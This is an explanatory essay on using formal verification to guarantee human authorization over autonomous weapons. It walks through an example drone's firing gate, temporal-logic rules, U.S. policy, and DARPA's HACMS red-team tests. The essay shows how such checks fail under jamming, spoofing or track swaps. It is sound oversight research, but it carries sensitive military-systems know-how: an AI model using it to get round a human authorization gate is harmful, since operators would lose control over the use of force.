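# Formal Verification of Human Command in Autonomous Military Systems: What Can Be Proved and What Can Only Be Tested

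## Human command over weapons and the idea of a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system has a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers use it on computer chips, railway signalling and flight software, where a fault that turns up once in a billion runs can still kill people. Human command over weapons, an older idea from military law and policy, means that a person with authority decides on the use of force and answers for that decision. Formal verification has become relevant to human command because armed forces are building machines that find targets with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Those machines also have to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

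Policy documents use ordinary language to demand human command, but a proof needs a *specification*, a statement exact enough that anything the machine does either satisfies or violates it. A natural candidate is the *human-command invariant*, which requires that the weapon system, in every state it can reach, use force only under a valid human authorization that nobody has revoked. Most of the difficulty is in defining "valid" and "revoked".

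### An armed aircraft in four parts

In a hypothetical system, an uncrewed aircraft with two missiles patrols a stretch of road. A neural network processes the camera images and proposes targets, marking each vehicle with a box, a label such as "rocket launcher", and a confidence score. A radio link carries the proposal to a ground station, where an operator compares the picture with the day's orders and either authorizes an attack or does not. The same link carries the answer back to the authorization gate, a small piece of conventional software connected to a switch in the missile's firing circuit.

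Suppose the operator sends a message authorizing an attack on one vehicle within the next two minutes. The gate checks that the message carries the operator's cryptographic key, that it names the vehicle the missile is now tracking, that the two minutes have not run out, and that no revocation has arrived. If all four checks succeed, the gate closes the switch and the missile can fire. The network has no connection to the switch except through the gate, so a wrong label cannot release the missile on its own, though it can mislead the operator.

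### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank candidate targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target.

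The aircraft on the road is semi-autonomous as long as the operator picks each target. If it is given a mode in which it fires unless the operator objects, the same hardware becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The operator may also pick a specific target group, which under the directive can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not "any tank of this model."

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though certain defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons skip the review if they have no mode in which their designers intend them to act autonomously. A proof can establish that software lacks a particular mode, but the directive's criterion is what the designers intend, not what the code can reach.

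The directive's central requirement for all these weapons is a design that allows commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Its glossary does not define the phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the words "human in the loop" were left out on purpose. He takes human judgment to mean an informed decision by an accountable person before the use of force, possibly well before the shot. He rejects the reading, common among officials and commentators, that a person must approve each attack.

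Three of Horowitz's cases show how broadly the requirement for human judgment can be read. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, has an automatic mode for attacks with more incoming missiles than a person can track. The judgment lies in the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to switch modes. A future air-to-air missile might look for its own target after launch, with no way to overrule it, so the judgment lies in the decision to launch. In what Horowitz calls a harder case, a commander sends an uncrewed combat aircraft to hunt enemy bombers, and it fires on each one it identifies without further approval. Horowitz wants faster adoption of such weapons, and the permissive reading suits that aim, but the wording supports that reading. The design has to allow judgment, and the text does not specify how often or how late a human must decide.

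The scope of an authorization changes what a proof of "force only under a valid authorization" establishes. An authorization could cover a single vehicle for two minutes or every bomber in a sector for a night, and a gate could enforce either. The aircraft on the road has the narrow kind, which is stricter than the directive requires.

Another requirement is easier to express mathematically. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The time limit and geographic boundary are easy to formalize, but the intentions behind them are harder.

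The directive requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, enough to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts, but it does not require a proof. Its glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The glossary also explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

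### What the Senate text would add

In June 2026 the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee put a more detailed version of these rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that operators can supervise a weapon during its mission and can intervene in or terminate its use of force at all stages. It also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when the system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. Operators would have to receive enough information about the weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it, and the system would have to keep records for review after an engagement.

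All of this applies "to the maximum extent practicable". The clauses on supervision, intervention and manual control carry a second qualifier, "when appropriate given system design". Some such qualifier was probably unavoidable, because an aircraft whose only link is jammed cannot receive manual commands, but it also lets a designer narrow the duty by choosing the design. The list is a better starting point for a specification than the directive's single phrase because it names functions that a system either has or lacks, such as a way to terminate an attack.

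The bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels according to how much risk a malfunction would pose to human life or safety, but it does not state what the human must do at each. The level mainly determines how much of the testing regime applies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) accurately described the measure as essentially a ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but because the bill leaves that term undefined, how strict the ban is will depend on how officials interpret it.

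The bill and the directive also define autonomy differently. Under the bill, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it homes in by itself on a class of target that a human designated before launch. The directive does not treat a class of targets as an operator's selection, so the same missile could be autonomous under the directive but not under the bill. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats this lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The bill would also cover AI that supports the decision to engage a target in lethal operations, so it would probably cover the network on the example aircraft, even though the aircraft is only semi-autonomous.

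Much of the wording comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill would have required an independent team to attack certain autonomous weapons, under jamming and loss of communications, before the Pentagon could field them. The committee kept a general duty to test against adaptive adversaries but dropped the independent team. That duty would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut for that office.

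None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, and the House released a text the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. The directive may change as well. Horowitz noted in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace it, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reported that the House's earlier version of the bill mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. In mid-2026 the Senate was still using the directive's 2023 text as the baseline for its drafting. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years,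 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### What a proof is

To prove something about the gate, an engineer first replaces it with a model consisting of a set of states, a starting state, and rules for moving from one state to another. The Department of Defense directive uses similar concepts, not for proofs but in its rules for when a modified weapon needs more testing. It defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and a "state transition matrix" as a description of how the system can move between such states.

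Here is about the smallest useful model of the gate. Let A be 1 when the gate's memory holds a valid authorization and 0 when it does not. Let R be 1 when the firing circuit is closed, so that the missile can fire, and 0 when the circuit is open. The model starts in the state (A, R) = (0, 0) and has three moves:

- *Authorize*: A becomes 1.
- *Close the circuit*: R becomes 1. This move is possible only when A = 1.
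- *Revoke*: A becomes 0.

An *invariant* is a statement that holds in every state the model can reach from its start. The invariant needed here is R ≤ A, which means the circuit is never closed without an authorization. Of the four combinations of A and R, only (0, 1) violates it.

In *model checking*, a program examines every reachable state. From (0, 0), authorizing leads to (1, 0), and closing the circuit leads to (1, 1). Revoking then leads to (0, 1), which is the forbidden state. The program reports the path as authorize, close, revoke. The rule for closing the circuit was correct, but revocation cleared the memory and left the circuit closed. If *revoke* sets both A and R to 0, the reachable states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the invariant holds. Realistic models can have billions of states, which the tools must store efficiently, but the principle is the same.

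The repair assumes that A and R change in a single step, as they do in the model. A physical switch takes some milliseconds to open, and during that time the real gate is in a state that the model does not contain. The proof is still correct about the model, but further proofs within the model cannot establish whether it matches the aircraft.

Listing the states one by one works only if there are finitely many. In *theorem proving*, a person or a program constructs a logical argument, and software checks every step. Suppose each authorization permits exactly one release. Let a be the number of authorizations the gate has accepted so far and r the number of releases. Neither number has an upper limit in the model, so there are infinitely many states. The claim is that r ≤ a always. Both numbers start at 0, so the claim holds at the start. A new authorization raises a, which cannot make the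 claim false. The gate permits a release only when r < a, so r is still at most a after the release. By induction, the claim holds after any number of steps in any order.

Both invariants are *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens. If a system violates a safety property, a finite recording of its behaviour will contain the violation. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for example that every revocation sent by the operator eventually reaches the gate. No finite recording can refute that, because the message might still arrive. With a deadline of, say, two seconds, the claim becomes a safety property, because a finite recording can show that the deadline was missed.

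The difference between safety and liveness matters in practice for weapons. A gate whose switch is stuck open always satisfies r ≤ a because it never releases a weapon, but it is useless, which is why the directive's glossary rules out safety achieved by never engaging. A jammer who blocks every message can defeat any liveness property that depends on the radio, but blocking messages alone cannot cause a release without an authorization.

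In engineering, *verification* is checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking whether the specification suits the purpose. *Testing*, which means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the results, can serve either. A gate that should accept only one secret 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes to check, and a test rig trying a billion per second would need about 10²² years to get through them. A proof about the comparison routine can verify it for all of them at once. But two minutes may be too long for an authorization to stay valid on a road where a bus can pull up in twenty seconds. A proof about the gate cannot reveal this problem with the specification, but validating it in a field trial with operators might. Tests also exercise the real switch and radio, including details the modeller forgot.

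Defence documents use "verification" more loosely. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation in general terms and leaves the methods to test manuals. In the U.S. Senate bill, the word also refers to a finding by a senior official that is valid for three years. A mathematical proof does not expire, but it covers only the modelled version of the system, so it may not apply after a software update.

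We therefore have to ask which parts of "a human stays in command" engineers can prove about the aircraft, and for what model of it. A model of the gate can match the real gate very closely, because the gate's code has an exact meaning. The neural network is also exact, since it is only arithmetic, but nobody has an exact definition of a rocket launcher in terms of pixels to prove it against. A model of the radio link has to include an enemy who chooses which messages arrive. A model that reduces the operator to a button press leaves out the human judgment that the policy is about.

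Whether an authorization counts as revoked depends on the model. Suppose the operator sees a bus pull up and revokes the authorization, but a jammer blocks the message. In a model of the gate alone, the memory still holds a valid authorization, so the invariant holds when the missile fires, but the same launch violates it in a model that includes the operator's console.

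## Writing the human-command requirement as formulas

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with a few extra symbols for time. An engineer can use it to write a rule about every moment of a mission in one line, which a model checker can take as input. The most common version, linear temporal logic, evaluates a formula over a single run of the system, which is a sequence of states with one per clock tick.

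G before a statement means the statement holds at every tick from now on. F≤d means it holds at some tick within the next d seconds. The arrow → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

### Four formulas

The most important rule for the aircraft on the road is that it releases no missile without a valid authorization for that target:

G ( release(x) → valid(x) )

Here x is a track number, the label the aircraft's tracking software gives to each vehicle it follows. The term release(x) is true at the tick when the gate closes the firing circuit while the missile is following track x. The term valid(x) is true when an authorization for track x passes the gate's four checks. The formula must hold for every x. Without the track number, permission to attack one vehicle would also allow the missile to be fired at any other.

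An abort that the gate receives has to take effect within d seconds:

G ( abort → F≤d off )

The gate is "off" when the firing circuit is open and no release is pending. Read strictly, a requirement that the gate be off is too weak, because the gate could switch off for one tick and then continue the attack. A better version replaces "off" with "off W new", where W means "until, if ever" and "new" means that a fresh authorization has arrived. The gate must then stay off until a human authorizes another attack.

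The attack also has to end when its time or area limits are passed:

G ( (t > T ∨ p ∉ A) → off )

Here t is the time on the gate's clock, T is when the authorization expires, p is the aircraft's estimate of the target's position, and p ∉ A means that this position is outside the authorized area A. The rule comes from the Pentagon directive's clause on time frames and geographic areas. The formula also fits the clause's alternative, getting more operator input, because a new message from the operator can change T or A. But "always" is stricter than the directive, which calls only for measures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its limits. Scharre (2023), annotating the text for the Center for a New American Security, notes that this phrase replaced "ensure".

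Finally, the machine must not create or widen its own authorization:

G ( S⁺ ⊆ S ∪ N )

S is the set of permissions in the gate's memory, each combining a track number, a time and a place. S⁺ is the same set one tick later. N is the set of permissions that a signed operator message adds during this tick, and it is empty if no message arrives. Under the formula, every permission in S⁺ must come from S or N, so permissions can be removed without a message but added only by a signed one. If S is empty at take-off, then by induction every permission ever in memory came from a message signed with the operator's key. Without this formula, software could write its own authorizations and still satisfy the release formula.

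This last formula gets harder to interpret as orders get broader. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a four-hour flight in February 2026 in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew an uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands, which the software interpreted and executed. If such an order covered an attack, N would be the software's interpretation of the order. The formula would still hold, even though the software had decided how much the order allowed.

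### Machine state and the world

Everything in the four formulas is something the aircraft's computers store or calculate. The policy is about vehicles, places and what people intend.

| Wording of the requirement | What the gate can check | What the wording refers to |
|---|---|---|
| The operator authorized it | The signature matches the stored key | A person with authority decided on this attack |
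| For that target | The track number in the message is the one the missile follows | The missile is aimed at the vehicle the operator meant |
| Nobody has revoked it | No revocation has arrived | The operator still wants the attack |
| Within the time limit | The clock reads less than T | The scene is still the one the operator judged |
| Within the area | The estimated position lies inside A | The target really is there |
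| The operator used judgment | Someone pressed the button after the picture appeared | The operator understood the picture |

The middle column describes machine state, which a proof about the gate's software can cover. The right-hand column describes the world or a person's mind, which may not match that state. The two can differ even in the row about area, which looks purely technical, because an enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals can shift the aircraft's position estimate without moving anything on the ground.

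All four formulas can hold while the missile hits the wrong vehicle. Suppose the operator sees a truck carrying launch tubes, tracked as number 7, and signs a two-minute authorization for track 7. Forty seconds later the truck drives under a bridge just as a fuel lorry of similar size comes out. The tracker matches vehicles from one frame to the next by position, speed and shape, so it gives the lorry the number 7. Thirty seconds later the missile locks on to track 7, the gate runs its checks and closes the circuit, and the missile destroys the lorry.

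The release formula held because track 7 had a valid authorization, and the abort formula held because no abort arrived. The limits formula held because fifty seconds were left and the lorry was on the authorized stretch of road. Only the operator's message had entered the gate's memory.

An engineer could write a fifth formula, G ( release(x) → meant(x) ), where meant(x) is true when track x now follows the vehicle the operator picked. The formula is well formed, and observers at a test range who knew which vehicle was which could measure how often it held. But no variable in the aircraft contains meant(x), so the gate can only enforce a substitute. The gate might cancel the authorization whenever the tracker loses sight of the vehicle, even for one frame, which would have saved the lorry. This rule would not help if two vehicles passed so close together that the tracker swapped them without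 registering a loss, and it would cancel many sound authorizations on a road lined with trees.

Even meant(x) is ambiguous. If the operator mistakes a lorry loaded with pipes for a rocket launcher and the missile hits it, the missile has hit the vehicle the operator pointed at but not the kind of vehicle the operator wanted to hit. The Department of Defense directive leaves both readings open, because its definition of an unintended engagement covers force against any person or thing that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

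Parts of the directive reflect the same division. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons, and the four formulas are such requirements. It also classifies some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's view are ones an operator selected. For these missiles, the directive treats the match between the selected target and the one in view as a matter of probability.

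### Empty truths and conflicts

An "if … then" statement is vacuously true whenever its "if" part is false. If a jammer blocks every abort message, "abort" is never true, and the abort formula holds for the whole mission however badly the gate is built. A simple precaution is to ask the model checker to prove that no abort ever arrives. The proof should fail and produce a counterexample in which an abort does arrive, so the formula is not vacuously true in every run. The same check on "release" catches a gate whose switch is stuck open. It does not catch a bad value of d. If d were 600 seconds, the abort formula would be true but useless for a two-minute attack.

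One could instead start from the operator's console and write G ( sent → F≤d off ), where "sent" means that the operator has sent an abort. This is closer to the purpose of the policy, but a gate cannot react to a message that never reaches it, so it can satisfy the formula only by treating silence as an abort. Now suppose the aircraft must also finish an authorized attack when it is jammed, and the attack takes longer than d seconds. The gate receives the same input whether the jammer blocked an abort or the operator sent nothing. It must therefore behave the same way in both cases, however good its software is, and break one requirement or the other.

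Requirements can also conflict because stopping is dangerous. Suppose the missile's battery and motor start in a fixed three-second sequence, and cutting the power partway through leaves a live missile on the wing. A safety engineer would want a rule that keeps the power on until the missile has gone. If d is two seconds, an abort in the first second of the sequence makes it impossible to obey both rules. The rules are compatible in every run without an abort, so checking only that they can hold together will not reveal the problem. The right check is for *realizability*, which means that some gate could satisfy every rule whatever messages arrive. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) presents such a check for a NASA requirements tool.

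The tool can report a conflict, but people have to decide which rule to relax. The obvious fix is to change "abort" in the formula to "abort ∧ ¬ignition", so that the rule does not apply during the starting sequence. That leaves three seconds in which no human can stop the weapon, and the decision to allow this is written in a formula that few commanders will ever read. The Senate's draft would require operators to be able to intervene at all stages, so whether this exception is acceptable depends on the draft's "practicable" qualifier.

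The formulas also depend on whether the attack includes the missile's flight. If it does, the limits formula requires the gate to block a release when the flight would take longer than the time remaining, and no gate on the aircraft can satisfy the abort formula if the missile has no radio link after launch. If the attack ends when the missile leaves the wing, a gate can satisfy the abort formula, but the formula no longer covers the flight.

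For some weapons, stopping is more immediately dangerous. Switching off the Phalanx gun during a missile attack leaves the ship undefended. The directive's alternative to stopping, asking the operator for more input, also has risks. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), warns that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator may introduce additional failures.

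### Tracking and tracing

Much of the international debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control" instead of the Pentagon's "human judgment". An analysis from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the two phrases mean essentially the same thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of it, and proposed two necessary conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

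The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The two philosophers took the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they were not. Its behaviour must also change with the commander's reasons. The philosophers give the example of a classifier that failed to track. It seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

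Tracking concerns what would happen in other circumstances, such as whether the machine would have stopped if the operator had sent an abort. The arrow in the four formulas cannot express this. The truth of "abort → off" at a given tick depends only on what is the case at that tick, so the formula is automatically true whenever no abort is sent. A proof does capture part of tracking, because a model checker goes through every run the model allows, including all those with aborts. To cover the children in the same way, the model would have to include children and correctly represent how they look to the camera.

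The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The gate could work flawlessly in such a case, and no formula about the gate would reveal the problem.

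Their account does not require a human to approve each shot, since commanders, designers and even legislators can exercise control through earlier decisions. Nor does it guarantee lawful conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is to blame for the attack. But they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition just by following the official targeting procedures.

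Later work has tried to turn the conditions into engineering requirements. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations within which it ought to operate.
- The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
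- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The example aircraft already has parts of this. T and A define a crude domain, and the signed message links the release to a human action. But the signature does not show that the signer was aware of any responsibility, and T and A leave out most of what makes a situation morally significant. The paper raises as open questions how designers are to define the relevant human in a given case and how an AI should recognize a moral reason.

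Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* examines the tracking condition for partially self-driving cars. In the retelling by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, such a car can respond perfectly to reasons to brake or give way and still fail the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the gate could obey every button press while the attacks defeat the commander's aim of keeping the road open for refugees. For software agents, Baum and colleagues want people to write down such wider reasons in advance as rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human. They expect four kinds of failure: people may specify the wrong rules, the translation into machine-usable form may go wrong, the machine may not comply, or people may fail to inspect the results properly. Formal verification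 mainly addresses the third kind, the machine's failure to comply.

Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, gives reasons in *LAWS and the Law* to doubt that the translation can work. Schieman's example is a rule in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea and in the air. How restrictive the rule is depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, which even fluent speakers find hard to say. "Proportionate" and "necessary" are similarly hard to interpret. Laws also range from very concrete to very abstract, and following one often requires understanding how others bear on it. Schieman treats whether machines can ever manage this as an empirical question.

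Schieman's argument concerns a machine that has to follow the law by itself. With the aircraft's gate, the operator decides what is reasonable. The difficulty is then that the operator must exercise judgment, and no formula about the gate includes that requirement. An operator who approves everything without looking would satisfy all four formulas. The sceptics have the stronger argument on this point. Engineers can still formalize many of the conditions around the judgment, such as who may give an order, what it covers and when it lapses.

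### What structured requirements add

*Beyond Human Error*, an undated research summary from CRUSER at the Naval Postgraduate School, says that no methods currently link "desired system-level invariants" to software or control requirements that engineers can formalize and verify, particularly for teams of humans and machines. For the aircraft, the system-level invariant is the human-command invariant, and the software requirements are the four formulas.

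Taken literally, "no methods" is too strong. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, comes out of a NASA-sponsored project at Collins Aerospace that developed such a framework and proved at least some requirements of the resulting system. There are also tools for the step from sentences to formulas. The best known is NASA's *FRET*, short for Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, places it midway between natural language and temporal logic. The user writes restricted English with fixed slots for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and the tool generates the formula. One of NASA's examples reads: "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". The abort rule could read:

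`Upon abort_received Gate shall within 2 seconds satisfy attack_off`

Small changes in wording can change what a formula requires. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that FRET defaults to "eventually" when no timing is given, so if the engineer leaves out "within 2 seconds", the gate could take an hour and still meet the requirement. In the limits rule, a condition that starts with "upon" applies only at the moment the time runs out, so it would miss an attack started a minute later. "Whenever" covers both cases. FRET also cannot express "for every target", so the release rule needs an extra variable such as `track_matches`, which other software has to compute correctly. Farrell and colleagues used workarounds of this kind in seven of the 28 requirements for an inspection rover.

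Much of the benefit comes from the questions people must answer to fill in the slots. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner gave Farrell and colleagues 14 requirements in ordinary English. Discussions with experts and a study of the test cases expanded these to 42.

A project on robots that help people get dressed comes closer to human command. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalized 146 requirements from a hazard analysis over ten weeks, using about ten hours of an expert's time to clarify ambiguous points. Some requirements described the same behaviour, so they ended up with 117 distinct formal requirements. The largest drop, from 34 to 20, was in the category covering the robot's capabilities and the human's authority to override it.

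Formalizing the requirements meant replacing vague words with numbers. "Timely" became five clock ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "high accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These values are reasonable because they came from the expert's laboratory experience, but somebody still had to choose them, just as somebody would have to choose d for the aircraft. An engineer could also require a track number to stay on the same vehicle with a probability of at least 0.99. That requires a different logic, as *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) explains, because a formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a single run, while a probability covers many possible runs. The engineer would also need a measured error rate for the tracker.

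Some vague words remained. One of the original requirements was that the robot "respond appropriately" when it could not move a garment. In the formal version, the robot pauses, and before it continues it must notify the user and the variable `appropriate_user_input_requested` must be true. The timing is now exact, but "appropriate" is still there in the variable's name, and the logic treats the variable as simply true or false. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could easily become a similar variable in a weapon's specification.

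FRET does not supply the link that the Naval Postgraduate School found missing. Users can file detailed requirements as children of a general one, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this only organizes them. The tool does not prove that the children together imply the parent. For the aircraft, an engineer would have to write that argument. Suppose that only the operator can use the key, that the track number still follows the vehicle the operator picked, and that the missile hits what it follows. Then the release formula and the scope formula together imply that the missile hits only vehicles an operator picked. This is simple to prove, but the evidence for the three assumptions has to come from key-handling procedures, tracker trials and missile tests. Treating the operator's pick as a judgment requires a fourth assumption, that the operator understood the picture.

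## Proving the software that carries and checks commands

The authorization gate is small enough for engineers to prove it correct. The release formula covers only the tick at which the gate closes the firing circuit, but the missile leaves some seconds later, and the permission has to match the target until then. A stronger property covers this delay by requiring that, whenever the missile is armed, the gate holds a valid token for the target the missile is following. A *token* is the gate's stored record of an authorization that passed its checks.

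### An induction that fails, and its repair

Three numbers describe the gate. Let s be the number of the track the missile is following. Let k be the track number in the stored token, or 0 if there is no token. Let m be 1 when the missile is armed and 0 when it is safe. Track numbers start at 1, and the mission starts with k = 0 and m = 0. The model has four moves:

- *Approve(x)*: k becomes x. This move is possible only when m = 0.
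- *Arm*: m becomes 1. This move is possible only when k = s.
- *Fire*: the missile leaves, and k and m become 0. This move is possible only when m = 1.
- *Revoke*: k and m become 0. This move is always possible, and a token that expires has the same effect.

The invariant is m = 1 → k = s. It holds at the start because m = 0. Suppose it holds in some state and one move follows. *Approve* happens only while m = 0 and doesn't change m. *Arm* sets m to 1 only when k = s, and it changes neither k nor s. *Fire* and *Revoke* set m to 0. So the invariant holds after any number of moves, in any order.

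This proof works only because no move changes s. On the aircraft, the neural network goes on processing images after the operator has approved a target, and a new detection with a higher confidence score might switch the missile to another vehicle. The model needs a fifth move:

- *Retarget(y)*: s becomes y. This move is always possible.

The invariant holds in the state s = 7, k = 7, m = 1. *Retarget(12)* changes the state to s = 12, k = 7, m = 1, so the missile is armed and following a vehicle that nobody approved. A failed induction step does not always reveal a fault, because it may start from a state the gate can never reach. Here the gate can reach the starting state through *Approve(7)* and then *Arm*, with the missile on track 7. The signatures were genuine and the gate ran all its checks, but it ran them before the target changed.

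The repair binds the token to the track for as long as the missile is armed. *Retarget(y)* now compares y with k, sets m to 0 if they differ, and only then changes s. The invariant holds afterwards in both cases, because k = s if y = k, and m = 0 if y ≠ k. The order of the two writes matters in real code, because a program that changed s first and disarmed the missile a microsecond later would pass through the forbidden state.

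A stricter version would also erase the token, so that the missile could not re-arm when the network switched back to track 7. Commanders would have to decide whether to require a fresh approval in that case, since the invariant holds either way. Neither version helps with the lorry that inherited the number 7, because s never changed.

### What HACMS built

The repaired proof assumes that the five moves are the only way to change s, k and m. On an ordinary computer this is often false, because a flaw in one program can let an attacker overwrite another's memory. Air Force Magazine describes a demonstration in which attackers entered a quadcopter's mission computer through a flaw in its camera software. They then overwrote the keys that protected its command link and took control of the aircraft from its operator.

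The demonstration came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA wanted to find out whether formal methods could keep attackers out of real vehicles. The aircraft part alone cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

DARPA first hired a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the unmodified vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the testers had six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The larger test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues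 report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into it within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components.

The researchers then rebuilt the software around a formal model of the architecture, which lists the programs, the computers they run on and the messages that may pass between them. Each component in the model has a *contract*, which states what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE checks that the contracts together imply a property of the whole system. On Little Bird, the team applied AGREE to a NATO control protocol with several levels of authority, to check that a ground station permitted only to steer the camera cannot also set a new course. The gate does something similar when it checks each command against what its sender may order.

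Some claims do not fit into a contract, such as the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. A second tool, Resolute, assembled an *assurance case* for this claim, which is a structured argument that combines proofs, tests and assumptions. One branch of the argument concerned the encryption algorithm, and the other traced each message's path through the architecture model.

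The team designed a programming language for the components, called Ivory, which rules out memory errors by forbidding the constructions that cause them. Another tool generated the configuration and connecting code from the architecture model, so programmers could not add connections that were not in the model.

All of this software ran on top of *seL4*, a microkernel, on the mission computer. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls all access to memory and devices. A microkernel keeps that core as small as possible. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues report that its proof took about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years, on top of the two person-years spent designing and writing the kernel.

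The seL4 property that matters most for the gate is *integrity*, which means that a component can never modify data unless the access policy allows it to. A companion theorem, *authority confinement*, shows that a component can never acquire more rights than the policy gives it. On the example aircraft, the gate would run in one partition and the neural network in another, with one channel between them for proposing tracks. If the gate's partition also holds s, neither a bug in the network's software nor an attacker who controls it can modify s, k or m, so the five moves are the only ones available.

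### What the red team achieved afterwards

The red team had six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter, again with all the source code, and could not break in by radio. The researchers then put a Linux system with camera software in its own partition and gave the attackers administrator rights there, as if a first break-in had already succeeded. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers destroyed the camera application but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft.

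In February 2017 Little Bird flew its course autonomously while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the team behind seL4. DARPA later let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention try to hack the quadcopter, with its flight disabled, and nobody reached the command link from the camera.

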